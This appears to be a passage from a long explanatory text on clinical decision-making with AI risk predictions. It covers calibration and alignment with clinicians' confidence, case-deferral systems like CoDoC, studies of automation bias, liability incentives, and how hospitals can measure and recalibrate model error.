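A person can rely on a forecast and still improve on it with their own information. *Local trust*, a follow-up post, describes a weather forecaster who always gives the chance of rain as 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. A listener who hears "75%" thinks the chance is really 70%, but if told only that the forecast is at least 75%, the same listener puts the chance at 75%. This listener would rather let the forecaster decide than decide without a forecast. But if an action is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 72%, it is better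 still to hear the forecast first and not act on "75%", since the listener then thinks the chance is only 70%. The post makes the same point about a doctor who gives a treatment a 70% chance of working. A patient may rightly prefer that figure to their own guess and still improve on it by using what they know of their medical history.

### Alignment with the clinician's own confidence

Clinicians often have only a general sense of how likely an illness is, not a single sign with a known effect. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) examine whether a rational person can combine that sense with a calibrated report. They assume that such a person never becomes less willing to treat when their own confidence or the AI's rises. They prove that in some cases every decision rule that meets this assumption does worse than the best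 possible rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the patients who worry the clinician more are ill more often.

The smallest case in their proof has six equally large groups of patients. With numbers chosen to suit the running example, the true rates could be:

| Clinician's own confidence | AI reports 8% | AI reports 11% | AI reports 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | no patients | no patients |
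| Medium | 2% | 20% | no patients |
| High | 20% | 2% | 20% |

Each column averages to the reported risk, so the AI is calibrated. The rows average 2%, 11% and 14%, so the clinician's confidence is informative too. The best rule treats the three groups with a 20% rate and gains an average of 0.5 units per patient across all six groups. But among patients with a reported risk of 11%, it treats those the clinician is moderately worried about and leaves out those the clinician is very worried about. No sensible clinician would do that unless told to. The best rule that avoids this reversal treats all three 20% groups and one of the 2% groups, and gains 0.37, compared with 0.2 from deferring to the AI.

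The reports are right on average over the clinician's levels of confidence but wrong at each level. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that a similar problem can arise even if the AI reports the true rate for the data it has, because the clinician's confidence also depends on information outside those data.

The remedy is a condition called alignment. If one group of patients has a reported risk and clinician confidence at least as high as another group's, its true rate must also be at least as high. With perfect alignment, some rule that never reverses is the best rule overall. If violations are no larger than α, the best rule that never reverses loses at most α(B + 1.5H), or about 0.2 units per patient in the running example when α is 2 percentage points.

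Multicalibration produces alignment if the subgroups are the clinician's levels of confidence. The clinician would have to record "low", "medium" or "high" confidence before seeing the report, and the hospital would need enough outcomes at each level to recalibrate the AI separately for it. In the table, the reports would then become 2% and 20%, and deferring to them would gain the full 0.5.

The evidence that alignment helps in practice is still modest, and none of it comes from medicine. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 judgements about paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and personal income. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone only on the city photographs, where alignment was best. But the tasks differed in other ways that could explain this result, and the researchers advised caution.

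*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment in which 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65, after seeing 21 of the cards and then an AI's probability. The AI was perfectly calibrated in each of the three main groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Players whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess more often in the better-aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points, though part of that difference may come from the cards themselves. A fourth group tested the remedy more directly. Its cards were chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the AI was recalibrated to players' confidence, which improved guesses by only about 2 points. The recalibration removed only part of the misalignment,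 so a more thorough version might do better.

Alignment may also make it easier to learn how to use an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that a learner can find the best rule faster by relying on perfect alignment. It also finds, in data from two human-subject studies, that this can still help when alignment is imperfect.

### Dividing cases instead of blending opinions

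A hospital can avoid weighing two opinions by using only one for each patient. The best-known early system of this kind in medicine is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. A diagnostic AI gives each image a confidence score. Based on that score, a second, much simpler model either accepts the AI's result or sends the image to the usual readers, who work without the AI.

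The second model learns from past cases that include the confirmed diagnosis, the AI's score and the clinicians' verdict. For each score, it estimates how reliable the clinicians are compared with the AI, using the hospital's chosen weights for missed disease and false alarms. If it estimates that the clinicians are more reliable, it sends them the case. Few patients have the disease (one training set had 243 cancers among 12,169 women), so the system smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid learning chance patterns.

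Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. British screening uses two readers, and a third settles any disagreements.

| Method | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, sending cases to the two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC also cut the clinicians' workload by about two thirds. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI systems. With the other two, no way of using the scores to divide cases between the AI and the clinician would have brought a significant improvement. Dividing cases this way helps only if the score indicates where the AI is more likely than the clinician to be wrong, and the score cannot reflect a bedside sign that is not among the AI's inputs.

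Later work on chest X-rays suggests that it matters whether the AI or the physician reads first. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compares ways of detecting acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Accuracy was 81% for the physician alone and 85% for the AI alone. It was 87% when the AI read first and passed uncertain cases to the physician, but 82% when the physician read first and passed uncertain cases to the AI. The confidence intervals overlap, so the 2-point gain over the AI alone could be chance. The AI could decide up to 79% of cases, which may matter more to a busy department. *A semiautonomous deep learning system to reduce false positives* likewise found minimal change in cancer detection when it simulated a division of work on 14,831 past mammograms.

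These studies all reuse past images and readings. They assume that clinicians would read just as well if they received only the difficult cases, which nobody can check from old records.

A hospital can also combine the two opinions for some patients and act on the report alone for the rest. If the sign in the first example is equally informative at every level of reported risk, it can change the decision only when the reported risk is between about 4.4% and 27%. Below that range, even a patient with the sign has a risk under 10%, and above it, even a patient without the sign has a risk over 10%. The hospital could therefore reserve the bedside examination for patients within the range.

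### How blame can make a better AI do worse

A clinician who must answer for mistakes may care whether the AI made the same mistake. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a decision maker who suffers more from being wrong alone than from being wrong together with the AI. This decision maker weighs the evidence correctly, unlike radiologists in an experiment the paper cites, who ignored possible overlap between the AI's assessment and their own evidence.

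In a medical version of their example, 40% of patients are ill, the clinician's own reading is right 80% of the time, and the AI's errors are independent of the clinician's. One set of payoffs that fits their numbers is +1 for a correct decision, −1 for an error shared with the AI, and −3 for an error made against its advice.

The critical case is a patient the AI calls ill and the clinician thinks is healthy. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the chance that this patient is healthy is two thirds. Overruling the AI has an expected payoff of

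(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −3) = −1/3,

and following it has an expected payoff of

(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × −1) = −1/3.

The clinician is therefore indifferent, and any further improvement in the AI makes following it the better choice, although it is still wrong about two thirds of these patients. When the AI's accuracy is just below 75%, the clinician uses both sources and is right 81% of the time, but once it is just above 75%, the clinician copies the AI in every case and is right 75% of the time.

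The drop comes entirely from the unequal blame. If the clinician were blamed no more for a lone error than for one shared with the AI, they would start copying the AI only when its accuracy reached about 86%, and the clinician's accuracy would not drop at that point. Conversely, if outdoing the AI brings enough credit, a clinician whose own accuracy rises past 75% will begin to ignore an AI that is right 80% of the time, with the same drop from 81% to 75%. Lagziel and Tsodikovich suggest adjusting liability and rewards so that clinicians gain most by being right.

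### When clinician and AI disagree

Ethicists disagree about what a clinician should do when an AI's recommendation differs from the clinician's own judgment. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) set out three positions in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*.

Some hold that the clinician should defer to the AI. According to Pozzi and colleagues, Bjerring and Busch argue that a practitioner who cares about the truth should align with a superior AI, but worry that this undermines patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens consider deferring reasonable even when clinician and AI are about equally confident, because developers have probably trained and validated the AI on the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues reply that this may encourage over-reliance, and that clinicians must still answer to patients for decisions they may be unable to explain.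 They add that patients describe their illness in ways that an AI's categories may not capture. This last objection is strongest when the clinician has learned something from the patient. If the clinician has not, Hullman and colleagues' first case applies and the argument for deferring is strong.

Others want clinicians to be free to overrule the AI, such as when they cannot verify its output, and several ethical and legal guidelines recommend this. This freedom leaves the decision with the person responsible for it and lets them use information the AI doesn't have. But being unable to verify a report is not evidence that it is wrong, and a clinician who overrules every report they can't explain loses the benefit of anything the AI detects that people miss.

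Clinicians may have more legal room to depart from an AI's advice than they fear. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that higher average accuracy does not alone create a legal duty to follow an AI. The AI would also have to be lawfully approved, endorsed by the institution and relevant to the case, and the clinician would have to be able to meaningfully interpret its output. Unless all these conditions are met, a clinician who departs from the advice reasonably and openly should not be liable. If courts took that view, clinicians would face less of the extra blame for lone errors that drives Lagziel and Tsodikovich's result.

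Kempt and Nagel propose that a second physician should settle disagreements between clinician and AI. How much this helps depends on whether the second physician's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose clinician and AI are equally reliable and disagree, so that each has a 50% chance of being right. An independent colleague who is right 80% of the time raises the chance of a correct decision to 80%, while one who makes all the same errors as the first clinician leaves it at 50%. The extra work may be manageable, since *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) found that radiologists and a chest X-ray system in routine use disagreed in 6.5% of cases on average. But second readings would take time even when the disagreement did not affect treatment.

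Pozzi and colleagues think each response is sometimes right, depending on what the disagreement is about. In their example, a hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, a history of bleeding in the gut and chronic kidney disease. The doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding after bad experiences with these drugs. Guidelines do not settle the question, and Pozzi and colleagues stress that the AI and the doctor may both be wrong or partly right.

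The AI and the doctor can disagree about treatment even when they agree on the probability. Suppose both put the risk of serious harm from the untreated clot at 5%. If the AI recommends treatment above 3%, a threshold suited to a typical patient, and the doctor treats only above 8% because this patient bleeds easily, the AI will recommend treatment and the doctor will not. A second opinion on the scan would not resolve this. If the AI reported its probability instead of a recommendation, the doctor could see that they disagreed about the harm of bleeding, and could discuss that with the patient.

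## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

The guarantees in earlier sections apply only when clinicians follow the decision rules, and they don't always do so. In the running example, a clinician who distrusts a reported risk of 15% and withholds treatment when the midpoint rule calls for it raises the maximum regret from 0.5 to 1.5 units per patient. Clinicians can also follow the AI too readily. A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes benefits only if they reject wrong reports more often than right ones.

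### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Some of the largest effects come from radiology. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

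| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI, made them wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be, and asked for ratings that affected no patient. The table also compares the radiologists' results with wrong suggestions to their results with right ones, rather than to their results with no suggestions. Part of the gap may therefore come from the radiologists losing the help of a right suggestion, rather than from a wrong one misleading them.

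Experience protected readers against the AI's false positives in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

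An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Readers typically found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when working unaided, but only 39% when using the AI. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors.

Errors in a language model's written advice can also mislead physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three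 of the cases. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 73.3% in that group and 84.9% in the other. These averages include the three cases without errors, so the harm in the other three was probably larger. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether training helps, only that it did not prevent the harm.

Explaining the AI's recommendations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which recommendations from a systematically biased AI made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

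Other studies found less automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found it in about 7% of cases in a pathology experiment, where AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

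Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's help, and found the two sets barely distinguishable. This is evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but the trial did not test what they do when the chatbot is wrong.

### Failing to learn from patients' outcomes

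A hospital could detect a large deliberate misreport within days if it learned whether each treated patient had needed treatment (see the section on deliberate misreporting). Individual doctors may not notice one, even when they see the outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

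In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had been given. The physicians nevertheless gave the drug more often to the "highly sensitive" patients. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) quotes the lead author as saying that they then judged the drug highly effective for that group and only moderately effective for the other. In the second experiment the drug did nothing for anyone, and the physicians did not realise this.

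Acting on a label can make it look correct. Suppose a doctor gives the drug to 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and to 12 of the other 30. The doctor can expect 18 recoveries in the first group and 12 in the second, which seems to confirm the AI's classification. The error appears only when the doctor compares the treated patients across the two groups, because 70% of them recover in both. Each patient who goes untreated because of the label has a 20% chance of recovery instead of 70%.

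These physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and real doctors would have more information. But the experiments give a hospital good reason to calculate outcome rates itself instead of asking its doctors whether the AI seems to be working.

### Giving good advice too little weight

Clinicians can also make poor use of an AI that is better than they are. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays drawn from 324 patients, with or without the AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The combined opinion of five specialists served as the correct answer.

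The AI used only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve their average accuracy. Seeing the AI's probability improved accuracy when that probability was close to zero and reduced it when the probability was in the middle of the scale.

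Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its probability as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Giving the AI too little weight would do no harm on its own, because the radiologist would still move towards the right estimate, only not far enough. Treating the two as independent double-counts the evidence they share, which can push the estimate the wrong way, as the previous section described. A reader who combined both sources correctly would have had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Given how the radiologists behaved, the best arrangement sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see its output.

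How information is labelled can also affect what doctors prescribe. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish general practitioners a test result for fictional patients with a possible urinary tract infection. The result was labelled as an AI prediction for some doctors and as an ordinary dipstick test with the same accuracy for others. Doctors who saw the AI label prescribed more antibiotics.

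To judge how much clinician review helps, a hospital needs to know how often clinicians accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses measured both rates among 59 nurses and 9 physicians in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026). Each clinician judged AI recommendations in 21 written cases, 10 right and 11 wrong, and learned after each case whether the AI had been right. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, even though on average they reported trusting these less than the right ones. They rejected 16.5% of the right recommendations, a figure that may be slightly too high because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

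*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports better rates for physicians who ranked the output of a language model that could use tools. They trusted 23.9% of its incorrect outputs and distrusted 4.6% of its correct ones. However, ranking an output first is a weaker test of trust than basing a patient's treatment on it.

### How overriding changes the guaranteed payoff

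Take patients with a reported risk of 15% and a treatment threshold of 10%, with B = 9 and H = 1 as before. Suppose that most of these reports are right, and that the true rate behind the rest is only 5%. Treating gains 0.5 units per patient where the report is right and loses 0.5 where it is wrong. The hospital knows only that at most a share m of the reports are wrong. If clinicians always follow them, the guaranteed payoff per patient is

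0.5(1 − 2m).

Now suppose clinicians override a share v of the wrong reports and reject a share j of the right ones, and leave all those patients untreated. The guaranteed payoff becomes

0.5(1 − 2m) + 0.5mv − 0.5(1 − m)j.

If at most 20% of the reports are wrong, this comes to 0.30 + 0.10v − 0.40j. Rejecting 10% of the right reports then lowers this value as much as overriding 40% of the wrong ones raises it. The table uses the rates from the two studies just described.

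| Largest share of wrong reports | Always follow | Override 50% of wrong, reject 16.5% of right | Override 76% of wrong, reject 4.6% of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Clinician review raises the guaranteed payoff only if m, the share of reports that are wrong, is above j/(j + v). This threshold is about 25% for the nurse-dominated group and about 6% for the physicians. If clinicians rejected right and wrong reports equally often, review would help only if more than half of the reports were wrong. Many of the reports in both studies were wrong, and clinicians who rarely see a wrong report may be less alert to it, so the thresholds may be higher in practice.

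Review is more valuable when the AI advises against treatment, because a missed case does more harm than a needless treatment. Suppose the AI reports a 5% risk, which is right for most patients, but the true risk for the others is 30%. Leaving a 30% patient untreated forgoes 2 units on average, while treating a 5% patient loses 0.5. With the first pair of rates, review is now worthwhile once about 8% of the reports are wrong. But the British screening study suggests that clinicians may be especially poor at noticing what an AI has failed to flag.

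### Hiding, restating and rating the AI's predictions

One remedy is selective prediction, in which the system hides predictions that are likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to the clinician. The previous section's simulations of dividing work between AI and clinicians assumed that clinicians would then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, with 259 clinicians and the records of patients in respiratory failure.

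Each clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was contributing, first in three cases without AI and then in six with it. The researchers had picked out a set of 28 predictions that were 10% accurate on average. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. For the other group, a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician replaced any of these 28. The table covers only these 28 predictions. Its last column is calculated using the running example's payoffs and assumes that half of the patients have the condition, which is close to the share in the study.

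| What the clinician saw | Accuracy | Healthy patients diagnosed | Ill patients missed | Loss per patient at t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 27% | 39% | 1.9 |
| The wrong prediction | 56% | 43% | 44% | 2.2 |
| A notice that the AI deferred | 64% | 21% | 46% | 2.2 |

Hiding the predictions restored most of the lost accuracy but had almost no effect on payoff at a threshold of 10%, because it replaced false alarms with missed cases, which count nine times as much at that threshold. Missed treatments rose by a statistically significant 35%, though the rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. A real system would also have to identify which predictions to hide.

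Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 21 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but by only 6 among physicians.

Recalibrating an AI's probabilities may not change how people act on them. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed online workers the chance of rain before an outdoor event, or the chance that a borrower would repay a loan. Replacing poorly calibrated probabilities with calibrated ones made almost no difference to how closely the workers' decisions followed the predictions. Decisions followed the predictions more closely with a correction from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The correction shifts each number in the opposite direction, so that people perceive the intended one. It did not change how much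 the workers said they trusted the model.

This correction could do harm if a clinician uses a fixed threshold. By Nizri and colleagues' formula, people perceive a stated risk of 10% as about 17%, so the system would display a true risk of 10% as about 4.5%. A clinician who compared the displayed number with a 10% threshold would in effect be using a cutoff of about 17%, with a maximum regret of about 0.7 units per patient by the earlier formula for a wrong cutoff. The participants were also not clinicians, and following a prediction more closely helps only when the prediction is good.

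A third remedy is to show physicians which recommendations to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, its recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial did not test the two cues separately, and the traffic light would presumably fail when all the models make the same error.

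### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

The usual argument for human review is that a clinician and an AI together will do better than either alone. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found positive results in 121, but the studies generally compared the combination with clinicians who had no AI, not with the AI alone. They also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which it was uncommon for the combination to beat both the clinician and the AI.

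The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden also can't show what the radiologists added, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. Sánchez reports that, among 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. These results are strong evidence for giving radiologists the AI.

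Three experiments allow the full comparison:

| Task and measure | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning on written cases, median score | 92% | 74% | 76% |
| Complex sepsis cases, share of best treatments chosen | 32% | 47% | 56% |
| Respiratory failure, accuracy where the AI was mostly wrong | 10% | 66% | 56% |

The first row comes from a trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, which Sánchez describes. Access to GPT-4, now an old model, did not clearly change their scores, although the model did far better by itself. Nobody measured why, but the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *AI Consilium* reports a similar result from a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. Physicians did better with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether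 the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone.

In the second row's study, clinicians improved on poor advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for difficult cases, and a panel of experts rated every option. On past records of 6,928 patients, the AI's choices had looked better overall than the original doctors' choices, but not in complex cases. Physicians who saw the AI's recommendation chose that exact treatment in 27% of cases, compared with 8% for physicians without AI. The increase was similar for good and bad advice. When the advice was bad, however, physicians who saw it often chose a treatment one step away from it, which was usually better.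 They did better than unaided physicians, but the difference could be due to chance.

A list of treatments to avoid led to significantly worse decisions than a single recommendation, although Sivaraman and colleagues had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians from error. Some physicians wrote that a recommendation they disagreed with made them think harder about the patient. Correcting a recommendation in this way requires a range of similar options, which a choice between treating and not treating does not offer.

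Human review therefore lowers the payoff when the AI is right so often that clinicians do more harm by rejecting its good advice than they do good by correcting its bad advice. This is true of the task in the first row, if scores on written cases reflect what happens to patients. It will be true of more tasks as models improve, unless clinicians also become less inclined to reject good advice.

Clinicians may also become worse at catching errors as they use AI more. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies performed without AI, they found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

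### The physician's payoff under the law

A physician can see that the AI is wrong and still follow it, because physicians face legal liability that patients do not. Negligence means departing from the customary standard of care, and Sánchez points out that no custom has yet formed for AI. Physicians may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one.

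Extra blame for mistakes made against the AI's advice (see the previous section) can also move the physician's treatment threshold away from the patient's 10%. If the AI recommends treatment, a missed case might feel to the physician like a loss of 19 units instead of 9, which lowers the threshold to 1/20, or 5%. If the AI advises against treatment, a needless treatment might feel like a loss of 3 units instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 3/12, or 25%.

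If a physician correctly estimates a patient's risk at 7% but follows the AI's recommendation to treat, the patient loses 0.3 units on average. If the physician correctly estimates the risk at 20% but follows the AI's recommendation not to treat, the patient misses an average gain of 1 unit. Better training in spotting errors would not help either patient, because the physician has already spotted the AI's error.

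Blame for mistakes made by following the AI would have the opposite effect. If a needless treatment on the AI's advice felt to the physician like a loss of 3 units, the physician would reject a correct report of 15%, and the patient would lose 0.5 units on average. The size of these effects in practice is unknown, and Sánchez calls the idea that AI leads to more defensive testing an untested hypothesis. In an opinion article that Sánchez cites, Daniel Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first cases in which AI may have played a part.

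Sokol recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's advice with reasons other than the fact that the AI gave it, and that they record those reasons in both cases. If a hospital required a written reason only for overriding the AI, clinicians might correct fewer of its errors, because overriding would take more effort than accepting. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI, and they were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort.

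## How a hospital can establish the error bound

The midpoint rule needs a range for the true rate, and deferring needs a check of past reports against outcomes. Developers often provide neither. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models already in clinical use to predict future events. Developers had assessed calibration for 32% of them, and researchers had tested 27% on data from another source. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict outcomes for sepsis patients in intensive care. Of these, 38 reported calibration results and only three evaluated a model prospectively. A hospital will therefore usually have to measure the error itself.

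### Running the model silently

The hospital can start by running the model on its own patients without showing staff the reported probabilities, so that treatment doesn't change. The Boston researchers did this with the Epic Sepsis Model. Later, the hospital groups patients with similar reported probabilities and counts how many in each group had the condition. It needs the outcome for every patient in the group, because if only the patients who worried their doctors had a biopsy, the observed rate will be too high.

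The observed rate also varies by chance. If n patients received a certain report, the usual 95% confidence interval for their true rate is

observed rate ± 1.96 × √[observed rate × (1 − observed rate)/n].

The table applies this to patients whose reported risk is 15%, about 15% of whom turn out to have the condition. The threshold is 10%, with B = 9 and H = 1 as before.

| Patients with the report | Range for the true rate | Maximum regret from treating |
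|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% to 25% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 10% to 20% | 0 |
| 1,225 | 13% to 17% | 0 |

With 50 patients, the hospital knows the true rate to within about 10 percentage points, the range in the running example. With 200, it knows the rate to within about 5 points, and the lower end of the range just reaches the threshold, so more data would not change the decision for this group. Reports closer to the threshold require more patients. For a report of 12%, narrowing the range to 2 points on either side takes about 1,000 patients. If one patient in 20 receives a report of about 15%, the hospital has to follow 4,000 patients to find 200 with that report.

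Suppose instead that 24 of the 200 patients, or 12%, have the condition. The range is then 7.5% to 16.5%. Its low end is 7.5 points below the reported 15%, so the hospital could set e at 7.5 points. Applying the midpoint rule to the range itself is better, because 7.5 points on both sides of 15% would include rates up to 22.5%, which are very unlikely given the data.

The formula is inaccurate when few patients have the condition. If 3 of 50 patients have it, the formula puts the lower end of the range below zero, while Wilson's method, which is better, gives a range of about 2% to 16%.

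A confidence interval is also weaker than the bound that the earlier guarantees assume, because about one interval in 20 misses the true rate. If the hospital checks ten groups of reports, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 40%. To be 95% confident about all ten, it has to widen each interval by about two fifths, from 5 points to 7 for a group of 200. A hospital that only wants to know whether it can defer at one threshold can avoid most of this widening by checking decision calibration, which takes two comparisons.

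### Recalibrating the reports

A hospital can correct reports that are wrong in a regular way. The simplest correction shifts every report by the same amount in log-odds. In the running example, where a report of 15% means a true rate of 6%, the shift is −1. A report of 23% then becomes 10%, so the shift has the same effect on treatment as raising the cutoff for the uncorrected reports from 10% to 23%.

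A second number, the slope, corrects reports that are too extreme or too moderate. Platt scaling fits both numbers. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) names it as one of two popular methods, along with histogram binning, the bin-by-bin correction described earlier. The hospital can also refit the model, giving new weights to age, blood pressure and the other predictors, but this takes about as much data as building a model from scratch.

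Simple corrections need less data because every patient contributes to them. With 1,000 patients, 12% of whom have the condition, a hospital that fits a uniform shift can estimate the true rate behind a report of 15% to within about 2.5 points. If it counts outcomes only among 200 patients with that report, the estimate is within 5 points. The extra precision holds only if the error is a uniform shift. If the slope is also wrong, shifting the reports corrects the average but leaves the high and low reports wrong. The hospital should check the corrected reports group by group, using patients it did not use to fit the correction.

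Recalibration can correct a model like Model B in the first section, whose reported probabilities were far too low but still informative. Yet of the 56 models that Saelmans and colleagues reviewed, only seven were updated after they came into use, four of them by recalibration.

### Subgroups and changes over time

Subgroups often contain too few patients to check precisely. If a tenth of the 200 patients with a report of 15% share some feature, the hospital has 20 of them and knows their rate only to within about 16 points. To know it to within 5 points, the hospital needs 2,000 patients with that report. It should also expect about one false alarm for every 20 subgroups it checks. It makes sense to start with the few features that doctors have reason to think would move patients across the threshold.

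A model that was accurate last year may not be accurate now, because patients, tests and treatments change. Suppose 50 patients a month receive a report of 15%, and their true rate falls to 6%. After one month, about 3 of the 50 have had the condition, and the range for the true rate still extends to 16%. After four months, about 12 of 200 have had it. The range is then roughly 3% to 10%, so there is little doubt that treating these patients does more harm than good. By then, treating them has done about 80 units of net harm. If the condition takes a year to appear, the hospital treats another 600 patients before it has the same evidence, which does another 240 units of net harm.

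### When treatment changes the outcome

Treatment that prevents an event lowers the event rate a hospital observes, so outcomes are harder to interpret once doctors act on the reported probabilities. Models that estimate whether a tumour is malignant avoid this problem, because surgery does not change whether the tumour was malignant.

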